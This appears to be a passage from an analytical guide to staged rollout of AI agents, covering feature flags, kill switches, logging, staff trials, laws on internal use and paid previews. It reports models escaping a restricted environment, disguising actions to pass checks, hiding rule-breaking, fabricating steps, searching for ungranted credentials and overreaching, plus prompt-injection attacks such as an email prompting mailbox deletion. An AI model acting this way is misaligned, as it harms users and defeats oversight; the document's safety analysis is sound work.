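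A default that grants access is the most dangerous of these faults because it can admit everyone at once. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API* requires code that reads a flag to supply a default value. If the read fails for any reason, the program receives that value and keeps running. If an engineer set the default to "on", an outage at the flag service would give everyone the agent. The company would see a sudden rise in users whose logged reason for access is "error".

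LaunchDarkly's *Default rule* distinguishes the settings for a lost connection, a flag that is off and users who match no rule. For a new on/off flag, the last setting is "true" unless the developer changes it. A developer who adds a rule for employees and turns the flag on may therefore release the agent to the public.

Feature Flag Service's documentation contradicts itself about what a 0% rollout does. *Internal Beta* tells developers to enable a flag, set its rollout to 0% and add a rule for the company's domain, so that only staff see the feature. But *Evaluation algorithm* says that an enabled flag at 0% returns true for everyone. Before a trial starts, someone should sign in with an outside account and confirm that the agent is unavailable, then disconnect the flag service and check again.

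### Stopping an agent that is already running

Turning a flag off takes effect only when the software next checks it. Statsig's server software checks a flag when the code requests it, while its software for users' devices gets all the flag values at start-up. Suppose Dana asks the agent at 9:00 to answer 300 emails, and the company turns the flag off at 9:20. If the code checked the flag only at the start of the task, the agent will keep sending replies until it has answered all 300.

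The server should therefore check again before every action. Statsig claims that a check takes less than a millisecond, because the server keeps a copy of the rules in memory. But a server that loses contact with the flag service may keep using an old copy in which the agent is still on. After a few minutes without contact, the server should treat the rules as expired and the agent as off.

Even with these checks, the company should cancel running and queued tasks and remove whatever would let them continue:

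- **Credentials.** An agent often has a short-lived access token and a refresh token that obtains new ones. Nylas' *Microsoft OAuth scopes* explains that without a refresh token, a background job fails once its first access token expires. Revoking only the access token may therefore stop the agent just until it gets another.
- **Sessions.** Nudge Security, which sells security software, warns that suspending a Google Workspace user doesn't delete the permissions that the user gave to other apps. Many services don't routinely check whether those permissions are still valid, so a session can outlast the account.
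- **Scheduled jobs.** The agent may have arranged for emails to go out tomorrow. Nylas, which connects apps to mailboxes, stores scheduled emails on its own servers and has a separate command for deleting them.

GitLab's *Google Workspace Deprovisioner*, a list of what the software company does when an employee leaves, is a useful model for shutting off an AI agent's access. The steps include signing the person out of every device, deleting tokens and app passwords, and removing group memberships. If the agent has started other agents, the company running it has to shut off access for each of them too.

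The company should practise using the off switch on staff accounts and measure how long agents keep acting after it turns the flag off. If 1,000 agents are each taking 100 actions an hour, a five-minute delay allows about 8,300 more actions.

### What to log

Flag software may not keep the records that an investigator needs. OpenFeature advises against logging from the functions that check flags, because those functions run so often, and leaves developers to attach their own logging. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for feature flags in events*, a draft standard for recording these checks, covers the flag's name, its result and the reason for it, the user's ID, the version of the rules and any error. FeatBit recommends adding details of the model, its prompt and its tools, and using the same identifiers in records of what happened afterwards. For the email agent, the log should contain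 at least the following.

| What to log | What it tells an investigator |
| --- | --- |
| User, organisation and access group | Who had the agent, and through which group |
| Result and reason for each flag, with any error | Whether a rule or a failed check gave access |
| Version of the rules | Whether someone had changed the rules |
| Version of the model and its instructions | Which system was running |
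| Task, action, time and an ID for the credential | What the agent did, and what to revoke |

The company itself has to record the access group, because the standard reason "targeting match" doesn't identify which rule matched. It should keep the text of prompts and emails out of the flag's attributes, as FeatBit advises, so that the flag system doesn't also store private mail.

Suppose a volunteer's agent emails a contract to the wrong firm, although volunteers' agents shouldn't have been able to send anything. Engineers look up the task's ID in the log and find that the sending flag returned "on" because a rule matched in version 41 of the rules. Sending was off for volunteers in version 40, so whoever edited the rules turned it on by mistake. The company can now find and warn every other volunteer whose agent sent mail under version 41. If the logged reason had been "error", the engineers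 would have looked for a default that turns sending on when the check fails.

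## Starting with employees

Employees are the easiest access group to supervise because the company knows who they are. If the email agent sends a strange reply from Dana's account, an engineer can find her in the staff directory, ask what she was trying to do and read through the session with her. Her contract already requires her to keep what she sees confidential, and her manager can tell her to keep the agent away from certain mail. She can use the engineers' chat channel to report faults. If the trial goes badly, the company can remove her access without refunding a subscription or explaining the decision to a customer.

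Microsoft's internal IT organisation has a standing role as "Customer Zero", the first user of products such as the Copilot assistant, and passes what staff find to the product engineers. It also keeps an inventory of the agents that employees build, which makes it easier to find an agent and switch it off when something goes wrong.

But Microsoft's account is promotional and gives no figures on failures. Microsoft praises nearly 10,000 enthusiastic employees, called "Copilot champions", and presents Customer Zero as a showcase for buyers. Enthusiasts probably forgive faults that would annoy a customer, and a team whose testing is also used as advertising has a reason to play down the problems it finds.

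Dana's contract also doesn't restrain the agent. Kwon and Casper explain that internal versions often have weaker safeguards, which companies accept because they control the environment and know the users. So although trust makes staff a sensible first group, it can also make the trial more dangerous.

### What staff accounts can reach

Employees usually get a model before the public does. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). The gap has since narrowed. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that companies' internal models are on average about two months ahead of their public ones. An early version may not yet have had the training that corrects its worst behaviour, so staff can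 encounter problems that are fixed before release.

Delaney and colleagues also note that internal models, and the people using them, can often reach training systems, model weights, security controls and the software that runs safety tests. While an agent that ruins a customer's inbox harms that customer and perhaps some correspondents, one that corrupts training data or test code could also affect later models. Delaney and colleagues warn that such damage may build up and be hard to detect. Employees may also connect an internal system to other AI systems, and Kwon and Casper point out that the combination can behave in ways that none of its parts would alone.

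Some employees have more of this access than others, so it matters which employees go first. Suppose 40 of the email agent's 500 staff testers can change the live product or the training systems. If the company started with the other 460, it would lose little feedback about email, and an agent that misbehaved would have no credentials for the most valuable systems. Those 460 should get the version and safeguards that the company plans to give customers, so that the trial tests the product customers will use.

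For a coding agent the choice is harder, because the engineers with the riskiest access are the people the tool is for.

### How OpenAI stopped and restarted a staff trial

In July 2026 OpenAI described a trial of a model built to work unaided for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to a limited number of staff and monitored what it did. This monitoring revealed failures that the company's tests had missed.

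Earlier models generally gave up when a security restriction blocked them, but this one often kept looking for a way round. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for a public post. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment to do so. In another case, an automatic check blocked something the model was trying to do, and the model disguised it until it got past the check. OpenAI concluded from the second case that each step could look acceptable while the whole sequence led to something nobody would have approved.

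OpenAI quickly withdrew the public post, but other participants in the benchmark had already seen it and used its method in their own entries. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The copying began before OpenAI paused access. The staff-only limit had kept outsiders from using the model, but not from using what it published. The post described a technique for training small language models and seems to have harmed nobody, but a rollback would have been just as ineffective if the model had posted customers' files.

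After several such incidents, OpenAI paused internal use and changed the model and the controls around it. Engineers wrote tests based on the failures, and OpenAI reports that improving the model on those tests also made it safer in real use. The company found that the model retained instructions less well in long sessions, and trained it to keep following them. OpenAI also built a monitor that checks the whole history of a task instead of one action at a time. The monitor can pause a session and alert the employee, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue.

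OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access, still under monitoring, and several weeks later had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't say how many cases the company ran or what share the safeguards caught before and after, so outsiders can't judge the replay. A model also doesn't repeat itself exactly, as OpenAI acknowledges, so a clean second run may only mean that the model didn't try the same thing again. The replay also tested the monitor on kinds of failure that its designers already knew about.

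The "low severity" label is also open to question. One of the misses was a command that would have stopped every program the model had permission to stop on its machine, and it did no damage because it happened to time out. The report of no serious circumvention covers the restored model under its new safeguards, while the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that same month were running with reduced safeguards.

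Still, the pause is good evidence for starting small. OpenAI could withdraw the model from a few employees and take its time fixing it, whereas customers who had built their work around the model would have pressed OpenAI to bring it back.

### Anthropic's review before staff use

OpenAI found its model's worst behavior after staff had begun using it, while Anthropic tried to find such problems before staff used its model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview explains that the company used to give staff a new version as soon as its tests during training looked good enough. Because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than its predecessors, Anthropic added a 24-hour period in which it kept the model out of its internal agent tools and let only a small group test it.

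During that day, specialists in security, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and the inner workings of models ran about a dozen checks in parallel. An automated investigator put the model through scenarios meant to provoke bad behaviour, once normally and once after researchers had suppressed its awareness of being tested. Security staff tried to get it to steal its own weights. The team also replayed a week of employees' real coding requests. Research leaders reviewed the findings, and on February 24, 2026, Anthropic opened the model to staff.

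The reviewers had found no sign that the model had coherent goals at odds with the company's, and it had refused to help with theft even under pressure. But they had also found that it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and that it sometimes made up steps it hadn't carried out or submitted proofs it knew to be wrong.

Staff use then produced a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving versions before the final one. One version posted an employee's code on a public web page against the employee's wishes. When a researcher asked another version to stop one evaluation, it stopped everyone else's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. Some versions searched for login credentials that nobody had given them, and in rare cases a version broke a rule and tried to hide it. Anthropic concedes that the 24-hour review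 had caught none of the most concerning behaviour.

Anthropic gives several reasons. Its automated investigator cannot easily imitate the very long working sessions in which the trouble occurred, and a one-day deadline encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. The worst behaviour is also very rare. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 100,000, reviewers would need about 300,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A large company's staff can reach that number by doing their jobs, but any dangerous session will then take place on the company's real systems.

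Anthropic also describes a conflict between keeping the test group small and testing the model in as many settings as everyday internal use would involve. A few specialists trying to break a model in a day will not give it the dull, partly specified, week-long jobs that their colleagues do. Anthropic faced this trade-off between one group of employees and the rest, and a company faces the same one when it moves from staff to customers.

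Much of what Anthropic knows about staff use comes from automatic monitoring of the records afterwards. The monitoring found attempts by the model to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model), or fewer than 100 per million. This figure counts only the attempts that were detected. Employees' comments on the final version mostly concerned a milder form of this behaviour, in which the model kept trying to get past an obstacle when it should have waited for a person. A small pilot with outside partners brought no reports of serious incidents, but Anthropic could probably see much less of what partners did.

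Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) argue in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that the episode is a strong argument against making tests before use the main form of control. They would put more weight on staged deployment, live monitoring, incident handling and permission that developers must keep renewing. They also note that Anthropic found signs of the model privately considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. Employees' real work should raise that suspicion less often.

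Their case is convincing for failures that a company can undo, such as a stopped evaluation that can be restarted, but weaker for code on a public web page, which a stranger may copy within minutes. A day's delay for review does little harm and might catch a plainly dangerous model. Anthropic intends to repeat the review for future models, with rehearsals beforehand and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

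### Staff reports in Muse's launch week

Unlike those two companies, Meta had a public launch date to keep when the incidents came in. In September 2026 it opened Muse to people in the United States, with a free basic version. Muse is an agent that can send emails, book travel and sell a car for its user. A Reuters report in The Standard draws on internal posts by employees who were testing Muse, including some from launch week.

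One employee wrote that Muse had been so useful in arranging a three-week honeymoon that it had become "the third participant". Another reported a serious security flaw in which an agent, asked to identify the toys in pictures of a child's birthday party, bypassed its guardrails and exposed the user's private iCloud photos. An employee who wanted Muse to watch for tickets found that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and ignored other errors without notifying anyone. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, complained that Muse kept logging him out.

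Vishal Shah, who runs AI products at Meta, told Reuters that the company had delayed Muse in April to make it more secure. He said the extra work had let the company "hit the minimum bar we needed" to let people use Muse, but that nobody could rule out mistakes. Meta did not respond to Reuters about the specific incidents.

The April delay shows that security concerns could hold the product back, but Shah did not say whether staff reports had prompted the delay. The posts from launch week didn't stop the launch. Meta may have fixed the photo fault in time or judged it very rare. A few posts that reached a news agency don't show how often Muse fails. But Reuters quotes no definition of the minimum bar, so an outsider can't tell whether an agent that exposes private photos would meet it.

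Someone also needs to have time to act on the reports. According to internal Meta figures in The Standard, major technical and security incidents rose 40% from the previous year because of a surge in AI-written code and problems with agents, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70%. Staff that busy can easily miss a tester's post about a strange reply.

Staff reports are binding only if someone decides before the trial which ones would stop the launch and who must answer them. For the email agent, the company could rule that any report of private data reaching the wrong person delays the launch until an engineer has reproduced and fixed the fault. A report that the agent keeps logging people out could go on an ordinary list of repairs. Without such a rule, the people who want to launch will judge each report just before the launch, when a delay would hurt them most.

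### Legal duties on internal use

Outsiders learned about these trials because two companies published accounts and somebody showed Reuters the posts. Some laws now require companies to tell a regulator about certain risks from internal use, although the rules are narrow. The main law is California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act copies much of it, and the EU AI Act takes a different approach.

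| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2025 |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, explicitly | Yes, explicitly | Disputed |
| Regular reporting | Confidential summary of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Nearly the same | Detailed model reports when a model goes on the market |
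| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code of practice |

CalMatters (2025) gives the start date for California, and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the one for New York. Kwon and Casper compare the reporting rules, and Delaney and colleagues give the deadlines in the European code.

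The duties on internal use in California's SB 53 apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. They concern catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An agent sending Dana's contract to the wrong firm falls far below that threshold, as does Muse's exposure of photos, so the law requires nothing for most faults in a staff trial.

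A developer must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model evading oversight. It must also review its safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper object that neither state defines "extensively". Daily use by thousands of staff surely qualifies, but a trial with 50 engineers may not, even if those engineers have privileged access to the training systems.

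SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must therefore publish a transparency report when it releases a new model to customers, but not while only its staff can use it. Instead, the state gets a confidential summary through a portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the governor's Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. CalMatters reports that the office shares them with legislators and the governor, possibly with trade secrets redacted.

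While SB 53 was before the California State Assembly, the Assembly noted in an analysis that the bill set no particular standard for what developers disclose. Kwon and Casper add that regulators in both states receive summaries without the underlying test results and cannot independently check those summaries.

A three-month schedule is also loose enough that a model can go from its first day of staff use to outside partners between two summaries. Anthropic's staff, for example, had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. The report would cover what harm misbehaving AI and malicious insiders could each do, what might lead them to do it and what access they have. This timing would have developers report when uncertainty is greatest,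 but no law requires them to.

The developer also has a large say in what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring is a "critical safety incident" only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Early versions of Mythos Preview hid some rule-breaking from Anthropic. The company judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, and a company that reaches that judgement will probably conclude that it has nothing to report.

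Employees can challenge such a judgement. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for concerns about catastrophic danger and forbids retaliation. But according to Kwon and Casper, the law protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, which leaves out most people who would take part in a trial. They found no equivalent protection in New York's RAISE Act. New York requires large developers to register, so the state will at least know which companies to ask.

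Congress could still override the state rules. In late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported that the main attempts so far had come from the executive branch and that none was a statute. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would bar states for three years from placing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, though one of its sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive. A Utah legislator objected to the bill's duration, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI," as quoted in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

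Pistillo writes that whether the EU AI Act covers internal use "remains an open question". The case for coverage rests mainly on definitions. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the company's own use in the EU. According to recital 97, an explanatory passage, a general-purpose model also counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

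However, the Act exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research, along with research and testing before release. Recital 97 also excludes models used in purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo concludes that internal use could fall under the Act unless it is solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper tend to agree, arguing that using AI to speed up work on commercial models shouldn't count as scientific research. Even then, they say, European regulators would mostly see a developer's general safety framework, because the detailed reports are due only when a model goes on the market.

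If an American company gives the email agent to its Dublin office, it is arguably supplying a system for its own use in the Union, and an agent that writes to outsiders is hard to describe as a purely internal process. Keeping the trial in Chicago would weaken the argument that the Act applies, but the Act also covers foreign companies when people in the Union use a system's output. Pistillo thinks this could include work that an internal system produces abroad and the company passes to its European staff.

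## Opening to volunteers and paying subscribers

After the staff trial, the company opens the email agent to volunteers and top-tier subscribers. Omar, an accountant, reads in the preview invitation that the agent may misunderstand his mail, and signs up anyway. Lena has paid for the top tier for a year because she kept reaching the usage limit on the cheaper plan. One morning she finds a button for the agent above her inbox, but unlike Omar, she hasn't agreed to try something unfinished.

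Lena's payment shows that she wanted something in the plan, perhaps the higher limit. The company can still ask for her consent by keeping the agent off until she reads Omar's notice and turns the agent on. Her plan then determines only whether she may join. The email agent's rule list works this way, because it excludes anyone whose consent is not "yes", whatever they pay.

Volunteers and paying subscribers are harder to supervise than employees. The company can't order them to keep the agent away from a client's tax records, and it needs their permission to read through a session with them.

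### Claude for Chrome

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic launched a preview of Claude for Chrome, now called Claude in Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude read pages, click and fill in forms on sites where the user is signed in. Anthropic offered it to 1,000 subscribers to the Max plan, who volunteered by joining a waitlist, according to the company's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*. Max cost $100 or $200 a month, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025). Anthropic wanted "trusted testers" who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive.

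Anthropic's main worry was prompt injection. Before the launch, it ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude in an autonomous mode in which it asks for fewer approvals. Without new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, Claude deleted the user's mail after reading an email with instructions to delete messages for "mailbox hygiene" and a claim that no further confirmation was necessary. The new safeguards reduced the success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as those using form fields that people can't see, they reduced it from 35.7% to zero.

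These percentages are the shares of deliberate attacks that succeeded, so they don't mean that one user in nine would lose data. But if each of the 1,000 testers had faced one such attack in autonomous mode, about 112 attacks would have succeeded, which is a good reason to start with only 1,000 people.

Anthropic also limited what the agent could do. It blocked financial services, adult content and pirated content, and had Claude ask before publishing, buying or sharing personal data. Claude can now open financial sites with the user's permission, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*.

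The dates of the first five steps below come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025).

| Date | Who could use it | What the agent could newly do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 26, 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | Read, click and navigate |
| September 16 | 10,000 Max subscribers | Continue long tasks while the user is in another tab |
| September 29 | Everyone left on the Max waitlist | Work across several tabs |
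| November 24 | All Max subscribers | Run on a schedule, and carry out an approved plan without asking again |
| December 18 | All paid plans | Repeat a task the user has recorded |
| Second half of 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | Approve its own actions when a safety check passes them |

At each of the four steps from September to December 2025, Anthropic added both abilities and users, as Google did with Spark. On September 29 it also changed the default model, so if anything went wrong, engineers had to consider the new model as a possible cause along with the new abilities and users.

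Anthropic gave no attack figures in its notes on the two September steps. Going from 1,000 users to 10,000 multiplies the possible victims by ten, so the attack success rate would have had to fall from 11.2% to about 1.1% to keep the expected harm the same, all else equal.

### The attack figures behind each step

Anthropic published figures in November, when it opened the extension to all Max subscribers, and again at the general release. The tests changed in between, so the rows below don't form a single trend.

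| Test | Without added safeguards | With them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025, 29 attack scenarios | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, automated attacker, Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| 2026, stronger attacks, Opus 4.5 with November's safeguards | 17.6% | 16.7% |
| 2026, stronger attacks, Claude Opus 5 with current safeguards | 3.8% | 0% |

In the November test, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment and combined techniques known to work. Anthropic wrote that its progress had informed the decision to widen access, but that a 1% success rate is still a meaningful risk.

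Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that newer models eventually resisted every attack in the company's original evaluation, so the company switched to stronger attacks from professional red-teamers (people paid to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it). November's best safeguards had blocked more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5 in that month's test, but they blocked only about one in twenty in the new test. Subscribers who joined in November therefore had much less protection against a skilled attacker than the 1.4% figure suggested, though it is unknown how many of them encountered one.

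The current safeguards perform much better on the same test. Probes scan what Claude reads, and a classifier compares each action with the user's request before Claude carries it out. With both running, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in scenarios Anthropic rates as low severity. A zero on this test may not last either, since the old test also ended at zero.

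Outside tests also give reason for caution. The security firm Gray Swan found that a single strong prompt injection attack got through Opus 4.5's defences 4.7% of the time, rising to 63% when the attacker had 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5, against 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier, a security expert, thinks prompt injection can't be prevented in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

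When the preview began, Willison (2025) repeated in *Piloting Claude for Chrome* that he expected the whole idea of a browser agent to be "fatally flawed", though he credited Anthropic for devoting most of its announcement to the risks. The later figures show that known attacks now seldom work, but this only partly answers his objection, because a browser agent must also withstand new kinds of attack.

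Anthropic involved real users because its own staff could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the way malicious content appears there. This is a sound reason, but Anthropic does not name any fault or attack that preview users uncovered in its later posts. The closest it comes is saying that its library of attacks draws on "real-world monitoring" as well as automated attackers and outside red-teamers. The preview probably helped, but most of the improvement may have come from paid attackers, whose work puts no customer at risk. OpenAI said more about what it learned from its staff trial, describing particular failures that its tests had missed.

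### Other launches limited by plan or enrolment

Anthropic limited the first stage by plan and enrolment together. The three launches below relied mainly on one or the other.

| Launch | First group | Stated reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Operator, January 23, 2025 | Pro subscribers in the United States | A "safe and iterative rollout", and learning from users |
| Microsoft's agent workspace for Windows, announced in late 2025 | Windows Insiders, who sign up to test early versions | Gathering feedback and strengthening security |
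| Google's information agents, June 12, 2026 | AI Ultra subscribers | None, beyond calling them a "first group" |

OpenAI's Operator was an agent that used its own browser to order groceries or fill in forms. In *Introducing Operator* (2025), OpenAI said it planned to extend the agent to cheaper plans once it was confident in its "safety and usability at scale", but did not say how it would measure that confidence. The agent was also unreliable. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent*, the model behind it completed 38.1% of tasks on OSWorld, a test of general computer use, and 87% on WebVoyager, a test of web tasks. Operator was still limited to Pro users after OpenAI moved it to a newer model, an upgrade that VentureBeat's *OpenAI updates Operator to o3* presented as a reason to buy the $200 plan. In July 2025 OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System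 Card* (2025) describes the new agent's protections as an expansion of controls from Operator's preview, so at least some of the safety work carried over.

Google's choice of who gets a feature looks more commercial. Its information agents watch the web for news on a topic and send updates. In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* promised them to Pro and Ultra subscribers, but according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Expands AI Mode With Information Agents*, only Ultra subscribers got them in June. The same May announcement said Google planned to let everyone in the United States ask it to telephone local businesses for them. These calls affect other people more directly than updates sent to a subscriber, so if Google had been sorting features by risk, we would expect it to offer the calls to the smaller group.

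Microsoft limited the preview of its Windows agent features to Insiders, who had already chosen to use early software, and Windows leaves the features off until someone enables them. In *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), Microsoft promised more detailed security and privacy controls before general release and explained that agents get an account separate from the user's, so that Windows can restrict their access. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes this preview as one phase of a gradual release.

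But in Windows, one person can opt in for others. According to Geek Rewind's *How to Turn On or Off Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, an administrator has to enable the features, and the setting then applies to every user of the PC. On a family computer, a father could enrol his daughter's account without her knowing. The company behind the email agent should ask each account holder, even when an employer or a parent has agreed.

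The length of a stage is another clue to its purpose. Anthropic opened Cowork, its agent for office work, to Max subscribers on January 12, 2026, and to the cheaper Pro plan four days later, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. Four days is long enough to see whether the servers can handle the load or to catch an obvious fault, but too short to learn much about rare attacks. Claude for Chrome, by contrast, took almost four months to reach Pro.

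### What a preview notice has to tell people

Omar's consent means little if the company tells him only that the agent "may make mistakes". He needs to know which mistakes the company has already seen, how often they happened, what the agent can access, what data the company keeps and how he can leave. A notice for the email agent might read as follows, with invented figures.

> The agent reads your messages, but not attachments, and writes draft replies that it can't send. In our tests, hidden instructions in an email changed its draft in 11 of every 100 attacks, and it addressed about 1 draft in 200 to the wrong person. We keep each draft and the message it answers for 30 days, and engineers may read them if you report a fault. The agent isn't suitable for mail you have promised to keep confidential. You can turn it off under Settings. It will stop within a minute, your drafts will stay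 in your mailbox, and we will delete our copies after 30 days.

**Known failures.** Anthropic published its 11.2% figure before anyone joined the preview, so testers could judge the danger for themselves. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* explains what can go wrong, including an agent posting private information on a public website, but gives no rates. A notice should also describe what happens when a safeguard fails, which volunteers need to know more than how it is designed to work. Google's launch announcement, *The Gemini app becomes more agentic, delivering proactive, 24/7 help* (2026), described Spark as designed to ask before spending money. Android Authority found a leaked set-up screen warning that Spark might in some situations make purchases without asking, which can be true even if it is designed to ask.

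Users can miss the important permission in a technical list. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome* explains each permission the extension requests, including "debugger", which allows Claude to control the browser. Few people would guess that from the name alone. Windows Latest (2025) similarly found that turning on the experimental features in Windows gave agents permission to read and change files in folders such as Desktop and Downloads.

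Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, so anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. Anthropic can also keep a copy of the latest screenshot when its automatic check reviews an action. Deleting a record may not remove it immediately. For example, Silicon Republic reported that OpenAI might keep deleted Operator data for up to 90 days to combat abuse.

Turning off Spark deletes the data in its remote browser and pauses scheduled tasks, but doesn't undo the changes it has made to files. If the user turns it back on, the paused tasks resume automatically. Cancelling the subscription ends the user's access to Spark, but any task already under way continues to the end. A subscriber whose agent is misbehaving could easily cancel without realizing this, so the notice should tell her to stop the task first.

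The company should ask testers for consent again whenever it gives the agent more freedom. Someone who joined Anthropic's preview in August 2025 could expect Claude to ask them before high-risk actions unless they chose the autonomous mode. Automatic approval is now the default in the extension's newer side panel. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* explains that a separate check reviews consequential actions, such as sending a message, and that Claude still asks the user before a purchase. Even if this check is more careful than a tired user, people who joined the earlier preview did not agree to it.

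### People who receive the agent's messages

Omar's clients haven't agreed to take part in the preview. The agent reads their confidential messages to him, and they may act on an answer it drafted. If 1,000 volunteers each use it to write to 30 people in a month, the preview could involve up to 30,000 people who never saw the notice.

Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for any message Claude sends. That gives users a reason to be careful, but recipients still have no choice about taking part. Anthropic also strongly advises against using the extension on sites that contain other people's personal information. In September 2025 the company promoted Claude's improved ability to navigate Gmail, but nearly every inbox contains such information, so a user who follows the advice can hardly use that feature.

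Asking every correspondent for consent would be impractical. Allowing volunteers' agents only to draft emails helps, because a person then decides whether to send each one. The company could also add a line to each email saying that an AI agent helped write it and giving an address for reporting mistakes. Recipients could then check a surprising request by phone, and their reports may reveal errors that the volunteers missed.

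### Price as a filter

Charging for access has some safety benefits. A high price keeps most people out, but the provider can't choose exactly how many remain. Anthropic still had to set a limit of 1,000 places on a plan that cost at least $100 a month. Payment also gives the provider a billing record for each account, which makes it harder for banned users to return unless they have another card or a stolen one. Subscription fees also help pay for the computing. Spark can run up to 15 tasks at a time, and Google gives subscribers to more expensive plans higher usage limits.

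A user's ability to pay doesn't show whether they are skilled or well-intentioned. A fraudster who expects to steal $5,000 will be willing to spend $200 on a subscription.

Limiting a preview to expensive subscriptions can also expose the most valuable targets first. Suppose a top-tier subscriber's agent reads five times as many emails as a typical user's, and she loses ten times as much in a successful theft. If each email is equally likely to carry a successful attack, her expected loss is 50 times the typical user's, and a preview for 1,000 such subscribers carries as much expected harm as one for 50,000 typical users. Anthropic asked for testers without sensitive setups but didn't describe any check on whether applicants met that condition. People who pay $100 or $200 a month for an assistant probably use it for work, where their accounts are more likely to be sensitive. A short questionnaire,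 or a rule that volunteers connect only a secondary mailbox, would limit the first group's risk better than price does.

Limiting features to paying subscribers also raises a fairness objection. PPC Land's *Google expands Search agents to all AI Mode languages for Ultra subscribers* (2026) complains that the limit puts information agents out of reach of most of the billion-plus people who use AI Mode, Google's AI search, each month. An Ultra subscription costs between $100 and $200 a month, according to Engadget's *Google is expanding access to its Gemini Spark agentic AI assistant*. BGR's *Anthropic Just Launched A Claude Agent For The Chrome Browser* likewise pointed out that Claude's preview required an expensive subscription and a place from the waitlist. If an agent saves its users several hours a week, people who can afford it get that advantage first. The provider also hears about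 wealthier customers' problems first, and may fix those before anyone else's.

Providers reply that the limits are temporary. Anthropic promised to expand access gradually as its safeguards improved, OpenAI planned to extend access to cheaper plans, and Google said that more people would get information agents that summer. This is a fair answer for an unsafe agent, because people without access also avoid the attacks. In August 2025, people who couldn't afford Max missed a useful tool, but 11.2% of the attacks in Anthropic's tests succeeded against it.

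The safety argument for limiting a feature to subscribers weakens once the provider considers it ready. Anthropic said its defences gave it the confidence to make Claude in Chrome generally available, yet it still offers the extension only on paid plans. Computing costs and the wish to sell subscriptions could explain that limit. A company that wants to include poorer users in a preview could give some of the places to free accounts by lottery and pay for their usage itself, without increasing the number of people at risk.

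## Restricting access to vetted organisations and to countries

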